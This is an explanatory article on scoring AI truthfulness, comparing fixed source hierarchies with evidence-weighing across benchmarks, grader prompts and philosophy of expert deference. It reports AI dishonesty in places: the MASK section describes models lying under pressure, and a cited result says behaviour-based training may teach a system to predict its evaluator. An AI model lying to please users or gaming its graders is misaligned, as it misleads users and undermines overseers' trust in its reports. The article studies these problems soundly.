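# Should truthfulness evaluations defer to a fixed hierarchy of authoritative sources?

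## What does it mean to rank sources when scoring truthfulness?

A truthfulness evaluation scores an AI system's statements as true, false or unsupported. Researchers mostly run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which get some factual questions wrong. Every test needs an answer key. The key is easy to produce for arithmetic, but for a question about a drug, a mountain or an election, somebody has to decide which sources to base it on, and the available sources often disagree.

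One way to score truthfulness is to use a source hierarchy, which ranks sources before the test begins by how much an evaluator should believe them. It might put systematic reviews of medical research at the top, then official agencies, then newspapers. When sources disagree, the evaluator takes the answer of the highest-ranked one. This takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and it keeps the grader's own opinions out of the score. But a system could then score well by agreeing with important institutions, whether or not those institutions are right.

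### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness differs from honesty, which is saying what one believes, without intent to deceive. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards on AI speech, defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, and as honest if it believes everything it states.

Honesty and truthfulness can each fail without the other. Suppose a mountain is 2,914 metres high. A system that believes the height is 2,921 metres and says so is honest but not truthful. If it instead says 2,914 because the user seems to want the lower number, its answer is true but dishonest.

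Because of this difference, a test of honesty needs evidence of what the system believes, which an atlas can't provide. The evaluator then compares that belief with what the system says. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave a model a prompt that pressed it to say something false, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and took a consistent neutral answer to be the model's belief. A statement under pressure that contradicted the belief counted as a lie. They used the correct answer only to measure accuracy, by comparing it with the model's belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of about 0.87) while honesty fell (about −0.60). Those models are old by now, but the result still shows that a high score for knowing facts is poor evidence of honesty. Ren and colleagues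 complain that developers often present truthfulness benchmarks as measures of honesty.

Beliefs are hard to determine, though, and consistent answers are only a proxy for them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may learn to give the answers its evaluators would mark as true. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a standard partly because an evaluator can check it without settling what it means for an AI system to believe anything. They also argued that an honesty rule leaves a loophole, because a system rewarded for false statements has an incentive to believe them.

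Truthfulness is difficult to score because nobody can compare a sentence with the world directly. The evaluator instead compares it with a reference answer, which the evaluation treats as correct. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that "accuracy" often means agreement with a predetermined dataset of this kind, which is narrower than truth. Evans and colleagues call whatever produces the verdict the "ground truth process". They leave its form open (a few experts, a decentralised body like Wikipedia, a set of AI systems) and accept that any version of it will make errors.

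A source hierarchy is one possible way to decide which answers count as true. If developers also train on the scores, this choice affects what the system learns. Friedl and colleagues warn that a system may learn to predict its evaluator. Under a strict hierarchy, that would mean learning to predict the top source.

### The fixed tie-break, step by step

A hierarchy is only a list until somebody adds a rule for using it. The rule at issue here is the fixed tie-break: the highest-ranked source that covers a claim settles it, whatever the lower ones say. The name is a little misleading, because the rule applies even when there is no tie. One source at the top beats any number below it. As a procedure it runs like this:

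1. Extract the claim from the system's answer.
2. Find which of the ranked sources cover it.
3. Take the verdict of the highest-ranked of those as the reference answer.
4. Compare the claim with the reference answer.
5. Score the claim true if they match, false if they conflict, and unsupported if no ranked source covers it.

The extraction step takes more work than it sounds. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had a language model split each response into statements that a checker could verify one at a time, which meant replacing pronouns with names and restoring missing dates. A response yielded about eleven claims on average. They also gave the claims a reference time, since a sentence about who runs a company can be true one year and false the next. (Their benchmark fixes in advance which sources may count as evidence, but lets no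 source on the list overrule another.)

In an invented example, an evaluator ranks three sources for the height of Mount Ostrel: the national survey (2,914 metres), then an encyclopedia (2,921 metres), then a newspaper (2,900 metres). A chatbot answers that the mountain is 2,921 metres high. Because the survey is the highest-ranked source that covers the claim, the reference answer is 2,914 metres, and the chatbot's answer is scored false. The encyclopedia's agreement with the chatbot does not affect the score, and neither would agreement from ten more encyclopedias. If the chatbot had answered "about 2,900 metres", the evaluator would have needed a separate rule about rounding.

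Suppose next that the survey has never published a height for Mount Ostrel. The evaluator moves down the list to the encyclopedia, and the same sentence from the same chatbot now scores true. Any method can reach a different verdict on different evidence, so the change alone isn't a serious flaw. The bigger problem is that the score sheet gives a "true" based on a stand-in source the same weight as a "true" based on the survey. The evaluator could instead mark the claim unsupported whenever the top source has no figure, but that would leave more claims unscored. Deciding whether a source has no figure can also take judgment. If the survey publishes a table of every peak above 2,500 metres and Mount Ostrel is missing from it, somebody has to decide whether that is a gap in coverage or evidence that the mountain is lower.

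Suppose the sources are numbered 1 to *n* from highest rank to lowest, and let *v(i)* be source *i*'s answer to a claim, or blank if it has none. The reference answer is *v(k)*, where *k* is the smallest number for which *v(k)* is not blank. Sources ranked below *k* therefore cannot affect the score, and on the claims the top source covers, the reference answers are wrong exactly as often as the top source is.

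### Institutions and kinds of study

An evaluator who ranks the survey, the encyclopedia and the newspaper is relying on their standing or record as institutions. Working systems already use rankings like this. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its instructions for a language model that grades other models' answers. The instructions put official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, corporate communications and, last, personal blogs.

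The prompts of *CAAFC* (2026), an automated fact-checker, likewise call for ranking sources by authority rather than popularity, but they separate measurement authority from regulatory and theoretical authority. A survey office, for example, has measurement authority over a mountain but can get the height wrong. A drug regulator can also be wrong about whether a drug works, but it can hardly be wrong about whether it has approved the drug, because its approval makes that claim true.

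Medicine has a tradition of ranking kinds of study instead. Such a ranking is called an evidence hierarchy, and it puts systematic reviews and randomised trials near the top. The terms need a sentence each:

- In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people to treatments by chance, for instance with a table of random numbers, so that, as NICE, the body that issues health guidance in England, explains, each person has the same chance of getting each treatment.
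- In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people without assigning them to anything; in one common type, the cohort study, people in effect (as NICE puts it) allocate themselves, so that smokers may differ from non-smokers in more than smoking.
- A systematic review, in the definition of *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a guideline for writing such reviews, uses explicit, systematic methods to gather and combine the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question.
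- A meta-analysis is a statistical technique that pools the results of several studies into one numerical summary.

Ranking institutions and ranking types of study can give conflicting results for the same claim. Suppose a health agency bases its advice on observational studies, and a newspaper reports a new randomised trial that contradicts it. The newspaper ranks below the agency, but the trial ranks above the observational studies. A list that mixes the two rankings, such as "reviews, then agencies, then newspapers", doesn't help until someone decides whether to attribute the claim to the newspaper or to the trial. The rankings also have different grounds. People rank agencies above newspapers because they expect agencies to be right more often, but they rank trials above observational studies because they expect random assignment to prevent the error that arises when people choose their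 own treatment.

### How much the ranking decides

People who favour ranking sources can mean different things by it. The mildest version treats rank as a starting presumption. GRADE, which *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* describes as the most widely used method for rating medical evidence, works this way. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of "high" and evidence from observational studies with "low". Raters then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent or imprecise results, indirect evidence, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is large or grows with the dose. *Incidence and mortality of acute aflatoxicosis*, a review of poisoning by a mould toxin, gives a cut in risk of more than half as an example of a large effect. Evidence from good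 observational studies can therefore end up rated higher than evidence from bad trials.

Another proposal uses rank only to choose between answers that the evidence supports equally well. In its strongest form, the fixed tie-break, rank settles the choice.

These approaches can give different answers for Mount Ostrel. Suppose the survey's 2,914 metres dates from 1931, and the encyclopedia took its 2,921 from a university team that measured the summit by satellite last year. An evaluator who treats rank as a presumption starts at 2,914 but moves to 2,921 because the newer measurement is better. An evaluator who uses rank only when the evidence is balanced has no need for it here and also arrives at 2,921. An evaluator who gives rank the final word stays at 2,914. If the survey and the university had both measured last year with the same equipment, all three evaluators would say 2,914.

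The grader that Zhao and colleagues designed weighs a source's authority together with how recent it is and how directly it confirms the claim, and an answer can pass by stating that the evidence is insufficient to decide. The judge in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has a separate label for conflicting evidence, which applies when some passages establish a claim, others contradict it, and nothing in them resolves the conflict. A fixed tie-break doesn't need this label, because the higher-ranked source always wins unless sources share a rank.

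The dispute is mainly over whether a source's rank should settle the verdict. If rank only creates a presumption that evidence can overturn, a wrong ranking does limited damage, and if rank only breaks ties, it will seldom affect the result. Evans and colleagues worried that making a single mechanism the arbiter of truth would shut out varied and self-correcting ways of finding things out, and they wanted many verdicts to stay provisional. A defender can answer that graders who weigh the evidence case by case make errors of their own, perhaps worse ones. The question remains open, and *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for reducing false output, lists how to choose an authority when sources conflict first among its unresolved problems.

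### Tracking the truth or agreeing with authority

On a favourable reading, the fixed tie-break tracks the truth, meaning that its verdicts would be different if the facts were different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain what knowledge is. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998), he held that a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true.

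Most epistemologists have since stopped treating "would not believe it if it were false" as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. Their main reason is that the condition implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because asking whether the answer key would change if the mountain were shorter doesn't depend on demons or on what "knowledge" means.

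A reference answer can be correct without tracking the truth, like the stopped clock in Bertrand Russell's example. Someone looks at the clock at a moment when it happens to be right. She gets the correct time, but the clock would have shown that time at any hour.

On the unfavourable reading, a fixed tie-break builds authority bias into the test. Authority bias means giving a reported endorsement more weight than the endorser's reliability warrants. *BiasScope* (2026) lists it among the faults of language models used as judges, which lean too heavily on institutions, cited literature or phrases like "studies show" and disregard whether the content is accurate. Deference means adopting a source's view because the source holds it, without weighing its reasons. It isn't necessarily biased, since someone who defers to a survey office with an excellent record may be giving it no more credit than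 it has earned. Whether a fixed tie-break gives the top source too much credit depends on how reliable that source is on the claims in the test, compared with everything the rule ignores.

We can distinguish these readings only on claims where the top source is mistaken or out of date. Where it is correct, an answer key that tracks the truth and one that merely defers to the source give the same scores. Suppose a rockfall takes seven metres off the summit of Mount Ostrel. The newspaper may print the new height that week and the encyclopedia may copy it the week after, but the reference answer stays at 2,914 metres until the surveyors measure the mountain again.

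## How do current evaluations decide what counts as true?

Very few AI evaluations include a full ranking of sources. The clearest example discussed here is the grading prompt from Zhao and colleagues, but it treats rank as only one of several considerations. None of the evaluations discussed here uses a fixed ranking of named institutions to settle disagreements between sources.

Most test makers decide what counts as true one question at a time. They pick a source they trust, drop the question if sources disagree, or adopt a professional fact-checker's verdict. Each choice favours some sources over others, so there is usually a rough ranking even where nobody wrote one down.

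### One source for each answer

The simplest design gives every question an answer key and a page that supports it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant. The test is largely too easy for newer models, but its way of establishing truth is still worth examining.

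Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. They count a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", as false. They compare this strict standard to the one for scientific articles or Wikipedia.

The answer key comes from documents, even though the standard is about the world. Lin and colleagues took the true answers directly from Wikipedia or another source they had listed for the question, then added variations. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?" they accepted that he was cremated, that his remains are in Forest Lawn Memorial Park, and that they are in Glendale, California. To collect false answers, they also searched the internet for misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and found several in which Disney is frozen.

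Human evaluators gave each model's answer one of 13 labels without knowing which model had written it. Each label had a score fixed in advance, such as 0.9 for "mostly true", 0.8 for a true answer with a hedge, and 0.1 for a mixture of true and false. Answers that scored 0.5 or higher counted as truthful. "I have no comment" scored 1.0 because it makes no false claim. A model could therefore get a perfect truthfulness score by declining every question, so Lin and colleagues also scored informativeness separately.

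About 80% of the answers closely matched a reference answer, and another 19% or so were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense, which no source could help judge. The evaluators had to check the remaining 1% or so on sites like Wikipedia and Our World in Data. They therefore judged nearly all the substantive answers by the reference answers.

Lin and colleagues checked their answer key by asking one outsider to choose between a true and a false reference answer on 100 questions. The outsider disagreed with the key on 7% of them. Lin and colleagues also marked 6% of the human participant's 250 answers as false. Some of these disagreements were probably mistakes by people working fast, and they estimated that someone who had read the instructions would dispute 2–6% of the verdicts. They also reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous.

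These checks measure whether other people agree with the answer key, and agreement is weaker evidence that the key is correct when both relied on the same source. The participant had internet access, and someone who looks up Walt Disney's burial will probably land on the same Wikipedia article that the question writers used. An error in that article would then appear in both the key and the participant's answer, and the check would miss it.

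Lin and colleagues describe no rule for choosing between sources that conflict. They didn't need one, because each question has only one supporting source, and whoever wrote the question had already settled any conflict by choosing it. That is harmless for a question about broken mirrors, since no serious source predicts seven years of bad luck, but it would matter more for a question about the right dose of a drug.

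### Dropping the questions on which sources disagree

Other test makers compare several sources and keep the questions on which the sources agree. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI had released in 2024. At least two people had each supplied a reference page for every original question, but some of the answers were still wrong.

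The reconciliation step came after Haas and colleagues had removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They used the original reference pages together with several language models that could search the web, and looked for conflicts. They treated two kinds of question differently:

- If the answer was a name, a place or a date, they removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or for which the sources pointed to more than one answer, and corrected the reference answer where they could. This took the set from 1,218 to 1,117.
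- If the answer was a number, they had a language model check whether all the sources fell within 5% of the original reference answer, and removed the questions that failed. This took the set from 1,117 to 1,073.

The reconciliation removed 145 questions, or about 12% of those that reached it. This step raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, from 54.0 to 56.5 on a measure that combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. Haas and colleagues then cut the set to the 1,000 hardest questions, partly to make up for the test becoming easier.

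Here a credible dissenting source can be enough to get a question removed, so models are no longer tested on it. A fixed tie-break would have done nearly the opposite by keeping these questions in the test. The original answer still has a small advantage, because the 5% is measured from it.

Mount Ostrel would pass this filter. Five per cent of 2,914 metres is about 146 metres, so the survey, the encyclopedia and the newspaper all count as agreeing. Whether a 5% margin is sensible depends on the quantity. One real question is about the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, which is about 33.77 degrees east. A 5% margin there is roughly 180 kilometres. For a city very close to the Greenwich meridian, the same rule would require sources to agree to within a few hundred metres. Haas and colleagues set much narrower limits for the actual grading, though. A model has to place Lilongwe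 between 33.7586 and 33.8022 degrees, a band less than five kilometres wide.

Haas and colleagues also dropped every question that relied on a web publisher whose site includes a file restricting what AI developers may do with its contents. This removed 809 questions, more than five times as many as conflicts between sources did. These publishers may be more or less reliable than the rest, but they were not excluded for that reason, so a test's sources can depend on considerations unrelated to truth.

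Haas and colleagues found that the remaining websites were mostly established encyclopedias, and took this as a sign that the sources were credible and varied. The sources probably are credible, but encyclopedias draw on much of the same literature and on each other, so agreement between two of them is less reassuring than agreement between two independent measurements.

### Agreement with trusted publishers

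Some test makers don't claim to measure truth directly. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) measured how far a model agrees with trusted publishers when a matter is uncertain or controversial. They write that in an ideal world, agreeing with trusted publishers would be one part of being truthful, but even trusted publishers make mistakes, so a model can agree with them and be wrong.

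The FactCheckQA dataset has 20,871 claims from articles by professional fact-checking journalists. To count as trusted, a publisher had to be a verified signatory of the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, which involves a yearly assessment of criteria such as non-partisanship and openness about sources and funding. This ranking has only two levels, signatories and everyone else, and no signatory outranks another.

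The membership test assesses how a publisher works. The publisher's record of correct and incorrect verdicts would be more direct evidence of its reliability, but using that record would require a way to decide which verdicts were correct.

Bashlovkina and colleagues turned the journalists' verdicts into labels with simple text rules. For example, they labelled a claim false if the word "false" or "scam" appeared anywhere in its verdict. The rules labelled 12,515 claims false (60%) and 1,710 true (8%). The other 6,646 (32%) fitted neither label and included half-truths, satire and claims that used to be true. The trusted publishers had judged these claims too, but their verdicts did not fit a true-or-false score, and the researchers left the claims out of the main test.

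For each remaining claim, the prompt included the date of the fact-check, the publisher's country, a question about whether the claim was true, and an instruction to answer yes or no in one word. The answer can depend on the date and country. For example, "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives" was true in the United Kingdom in 2019 but false by 2023, and it was never true in New Zealand.

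Since false claims outnumber true ones by about seven to one, a model that always answered "no" would agree with the publishers 88% of the time. Bashlovkina and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of two figures: the share of true claims the model accepts and the share of false claims it rejects. Guessing gives about 0.5. They tested three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model family from 2023:

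| Size of PaLM-2 | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 96% | 0.51 |
| Middle | 67% | 77% | 0.72 |
| Largest | 83% | 77% | 0.80 |

The smallest model answered no to nearly every claim. The larger ones agreed with the publishers much more often, mainly because they accepted more of the true claims. Most of this increase presumably reflects real knowledge. But the test can't distinguish a model that worked out the answer from one that had learned what fact-checkers tend to conclude, and Bashlovkina and colleagues say they aren't concerned with how the model reaches its verdict.

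Fact-checkers can also defer to another authority themselves. One claim in the dataset is that scribbling on bank notes makes them invalid. An Indian fact-checker rejected it in an article with a headline about what the RBI, India's central bank, has to say. A model that correctly rejects the claim is agreeing with a journalist who relied on the central bank. That seems fine here, because the bank has regulatory authority over notes, as a drug regulator has over approvals.

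### Faithful to the reference or factually correct

A separate problem arises when a grader compares a model's answer with the reference answer. Reference answers are short and models tend to elaborate, so a model's answer often contains claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines how graders treat those claims. In this literature, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is fabricated or wrong.

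They distinguish two criteria. An answer is faithful to the reference if the reference supports everything in it. It is factually correct if nothing in it contradicts the reference and none of its specific claims is untrue. Write *a* for the model's answer, *c* for a single claim within it and *R* for the set of reference answers. The symbol ⊨ means "gives sufficient evidence for", ⊭ means "does not give sufficient evidence for", and ¬*c* is the denial of *c*. A value of 1 marks the answer as a hallucination:

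- **Faithfulness:** *y*(*a*, *R*) = 1 if some claim *c* in *a* has *R* ⊭ *c*, and 0 otherwise.
- **Factual correctness:** *y*(*a*, *R*) = 1 if some claim *c* in *a* has *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or is verifiable and not true, and 0 otherwise.

"Verifiable" here means that the claim is specific, like a date, a name or a number.

Suppose a reference answer gives only the height of Mount Ostrel, 2,914 metres. A chatbot's reply of "2,914 metres" passes both criteria, and "2,921 metres" fails both. If the chatbot replies "2,914 metres, and climbers first reached the summit in 1887" and the date is wrong, the answer fails both criteria. If the date is right, the answer is factually correct but still counts as a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion, because the reference doesn't mention the first ascent.

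To see how much this matters in practice, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three existing datasets, including TruthfulQA, and had three small language models answer each. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second annotator independently labelled 300, and the two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Seven language models then judged the same answers, once with a prompt based on faithfulness and once with one based on factual correctness.

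The counts below are totals across the 900 pairs for four of the judges. A false alarm is an answer that the human passed but the judge called a hallucination, and a miss is the reverse.

| Judge | False alarms, faithfulness prompt | Misses, faithfulness prompt | False alarms, correctness prompt | Misses, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
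| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

The human grader had passed 499 of the 900 answers. GPT-5.4 rejected about three quarters of those with the faithfulness prompt and 15% with the other prompt, using the same references. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed much less, apparently because it had interpreted the faithfulness prompt more loosely. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, became too lenient with the other prompt and began to accept false answers.

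The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, which might have explained the improvement. To check this with GPT-5-mini, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a terse version of the correctness prompt. Only the criterion made a detectable difference. In another check, they removed the elaborations from answers that had been evaluated with the faithfulness prompt, and the false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

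Faithfulness is sometimes the right thing to measure. In a summary of a report, for example, an added fact is a fault even if it is true. But developers are wrong to report a faithfulness score as if it measured truth, and Valjakka and colleagues found this mistake in several well-known papers on detecting hallucinations. Many of those papers count an answer as correct if it shares enough wording with the reference, and the cut-off varies between papers.

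Under the factual-correctness formula, an answer that contradicts the reference counts as a hallucination even if the reference is wrong. The annotators compared each answer with the reference first and could consult outside sources only if that comparison didn't settle a claim. In effect, this is a two-level hierarchy in which the reference always outranks outside sources. Changing the criterion stops true claims from counting as hallucinations when the reference doesn't mention them, but it doesn't help a chatbot that gives the right height when the reference has the wrong one.

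### Wikipedia's ranking of medical sources

The best-known written ranking of sources in daily use is *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, a guideline on which sources human editors of the English Wikipedia should cite for medical claims. In the October 2020 version, the ideal sources are literature reviews in reputable journals, standard textbooks by experts, and guidelines or position statements from national or international expert bodies. The summary also includes the instruction "Cite reviews, don't write them", which means that editors should report how experts have weighed the studies rather than weigh the studies themselves.

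Wiki Education's *Poor medical sources*, training material for new editors, is blunter. It tells them to avoid blogs, the popular press and nearly all medical journal papers other than reviews. This includes studies by top researchers in top journals. The material explains that such a study isn't necessarily bad science, but that an article shouldn't rely on any single study when it could draw on a summary of many.

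This ranking leaves more to editors' judgment than a fixed tie-break would. The summary puts reviews, textbooks and official guidelines together at the top without ordering them, so editors have to resolve the conflict through discussion if a recent review contradicts a health agency's position statement. The guideline also carries a notice that editors should treat it with common sense and that occasional exceptions may apply. Changes to the guideline itself should reflect consensus, and editors who are unsure about a change should raise it on the discussion page first.

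Suppose a large, careful trial finds that a drug doesn't work, but the latest systematic review, now five years old, found that it does. An editor who follows the training material waits for the next review, while one who invokes common sense might mention the trial now, though others might revert the edit. Either way, people who have read both sources can discuss the case before readers have to rely on the answer. Automated grading includes no such discussion unless somebody adds a step for it.

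Wikipedia's ranking of sources probably affects AI evaluations through their reference answers. Lin and colleagues took many of their reference answers from Wikipedia, and health is among their categories. Encyclopedias also dominate the references that Haas and colleagues kept. When a medical answer in such a test comes from Wikipedia, the site's sourcing guideline has already shaped it, but the grader sees only the final sentence, without the discussion or the exceptions.

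### What developers ask of their own models

A truthfulness score can also conflict with the documents AI developers publish on how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Under this rule, an official position is usually strong evidence, but it doesn't settle the question by itself.

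OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revises often. It contains a fixed hierarchy for instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, a "chain of command" determines which apply. A fixed order makes sense there because OpenAI is deciding whom its model should obey, which isn't a question of fact.

*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, lists "Seek the truth together" among the main principles. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version included rules to assume an objective point of view, avoid factual errors and express uncertainty where appropriate. None of these guidelines on matters of fact ranks sources by authority. The latest revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, from August 2026, clarifies how a model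 should handle false or unsupported premises in a user's question.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), adapting a product to a particular country must not override any principle above the lowest level, "guideline", except to comply with the law. The commentary places the rule against factual errors one level higher, at "user". Together, these suggest that ChatGPT shouldn't state a falsehood as fact merely because a local government prefers it. An evaluator who puts official agencies at the top of a hierarchy would have to decide which country's agencies to use, and might then penalise the model for following these rules.

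Guidance like this conflicts with a hierarchy-based score only where the evidence favours a different answer from the top source's. In the earlier example, the survey's 1931 figure was 2,914 metres and the university's satellite measurement was 2,921. A model that follows Anthropic's guidance might answer that the mountain is probably 2,921 metres high, although the official figure is 2,914. Under the fixed tie-break, the claim that it is probably 2,921 metres high would be marked false.

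If the evidence is evenly split, a calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches how often it is right, should say so. But the fixed tie-break still produces a definite reference answer, and a grader looking for a match will mark "the sources disagree" as wrong or as no answer. Lin and colleagues were more lenient, scoring a hedged truth 0.8 and still counting it as truthful.

Evaluators can avoid part of the conflict by asking what a source reports. The correct answer to "What height does the national survey give for Mount Ostrel?" is 2,914 metres, even if the survey is wrong, and a model can give that answer without deferring to anyone. If the question is changed to "What is the height of Mount Ostrel?" and the answer key stays the same, the model has to vouch for the survey to be marked correct. A developer who trains on that score would reward the model for departing from the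 developer's own published guidance.

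## When does deferring to the best source beat weighing all of them?

People who write answer keys often have to score claims they can't check for themselves. If two cardiologists disagree about a drug, a grader with no medical training won't settle the matter by reasoning about the medicine. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two options for someone in this position, assessing the issue itself or assessing the reliability of the people testifying. It calls the first extremely unpromising because training gives experts a large advantage. A source hierarchy applies the second option in advance to every question in the test.

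The best argument for a strict hierarchy is that if you know which source is right most often, listening to less reliable ones can only move you away from its answers. This is sometimes true, and we can work out when with simple arithmetic.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Somebody has to identify the best source before anyone can defer to it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree:

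- the arguments that each gives, including how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices find experts' arguments hard to use because only an expert can check many of the premises. A novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, but a polished speaker may give that impression without knowing more. Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

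Goldman thinks track records may be the best of his five sources of evidence about experts. A novice can judge an expert's record when the answers become obvious later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. Experts who pass such tests can train or vouch for others, so a few checked cases can support trust in a whole profession. An evaluator could similarly test a survey office by comparing its old figures with later, better measurements. A ranking based on credentials has weaker support, since credentials mostly show that other experts agreed with the holder.

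Agreement is only good evidence if the experts reached their views separately. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. If *X* and *Y* are two experts and *H* is the claim, *Y*'s agreement with *X* adds support for *H* only if

P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

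*Y* can meet this condition without ignoring *X*. It is enough that *Y* examined *X*'s reasons and would have had some chance of catching a mistake.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that it always is, and argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement may still be some evidence, since the follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. An encyclopedia that copies its mountain heights from the national survey hasn't measured anything, but its editors' choice of that survey over another is weak evidence that the survey is good, though much weaker than a second measurement would be.

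### Letting the authority replace your own reasons

Goldman's novice keeps comparing experts, but on a stronger view, called preemption, you should stop weighing the evidence yourself once you have found an authority. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed this view for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), she says she aims to defend belief on authority, including the teaching authority of institutions such as the Catholic Church, even for people who value autonomy.

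Under preemption, the authority's verdict replaces your own reasons for believing or doubting a claim. You still remember those reasons but no longer count them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption but sets out the main argument for it, which she calls the Track Record Argument. Suppose an authority is right more often than you are on some kind of question. You could make up your own mind first and then lean towards the authority's answer whenever you disagree. You would then match the authority's error rate only in the cases where leaning changes your mind, and keep your own, higher error rate in the rest. Raz concludes that you can match the authority's record only by deferring every time.

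Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Arnon Keren argues for preemption from the nature of trust. According to Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Keren thinks that trusting a speaker means lowering your guard, and that someone who keeps consulting their own reasons is still on guard. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, so people can lower their guard without dropping it completely.

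Lackey's main objection concerns authorities who say outrageous things. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she should believe him. Zagzebski replies that a person can stop treating someone as an authority, as a patient could if her doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life. But the patient can only recognise the prescription as absurd by comparing it with what else she knows about pills, and Lackey points out that this is weighing evidence.

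Lackey also objects that preemption gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, because choosing the better-supported one would again mean weighing evidence. She adds that the track record argument doesn't show that always following the authority is the best policy, because someone who follows it except when they know it is wrong will do better. She would treat experts as advisers, like expert witnesses at a trial, where jurors may hear from both sides and then decide on all the evidence.

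Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a narrower version of preemption, in which an expert's judgment replaces only the layperson's own reasoning within the expert's field. His example is Sara, a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, there is no absolute fact about whether two events happen at the same time. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had already taken such experience into account. If Sara counts it again, she moves away from a judgment she has good reason to think is better than hers. The argument applies only if she has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

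Sara can still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and information about what other people think. Grundmann gives the example of an expert in mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time. If 1,000 laypeople, each only slightly better than chance, independently do the same calculation and all get the same answer, which differs from the expert's, he thinks their agreement outweighs the expert. He also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a patient in an isolated community, with no way to learn what other doctors think, might rationally believe the doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour.

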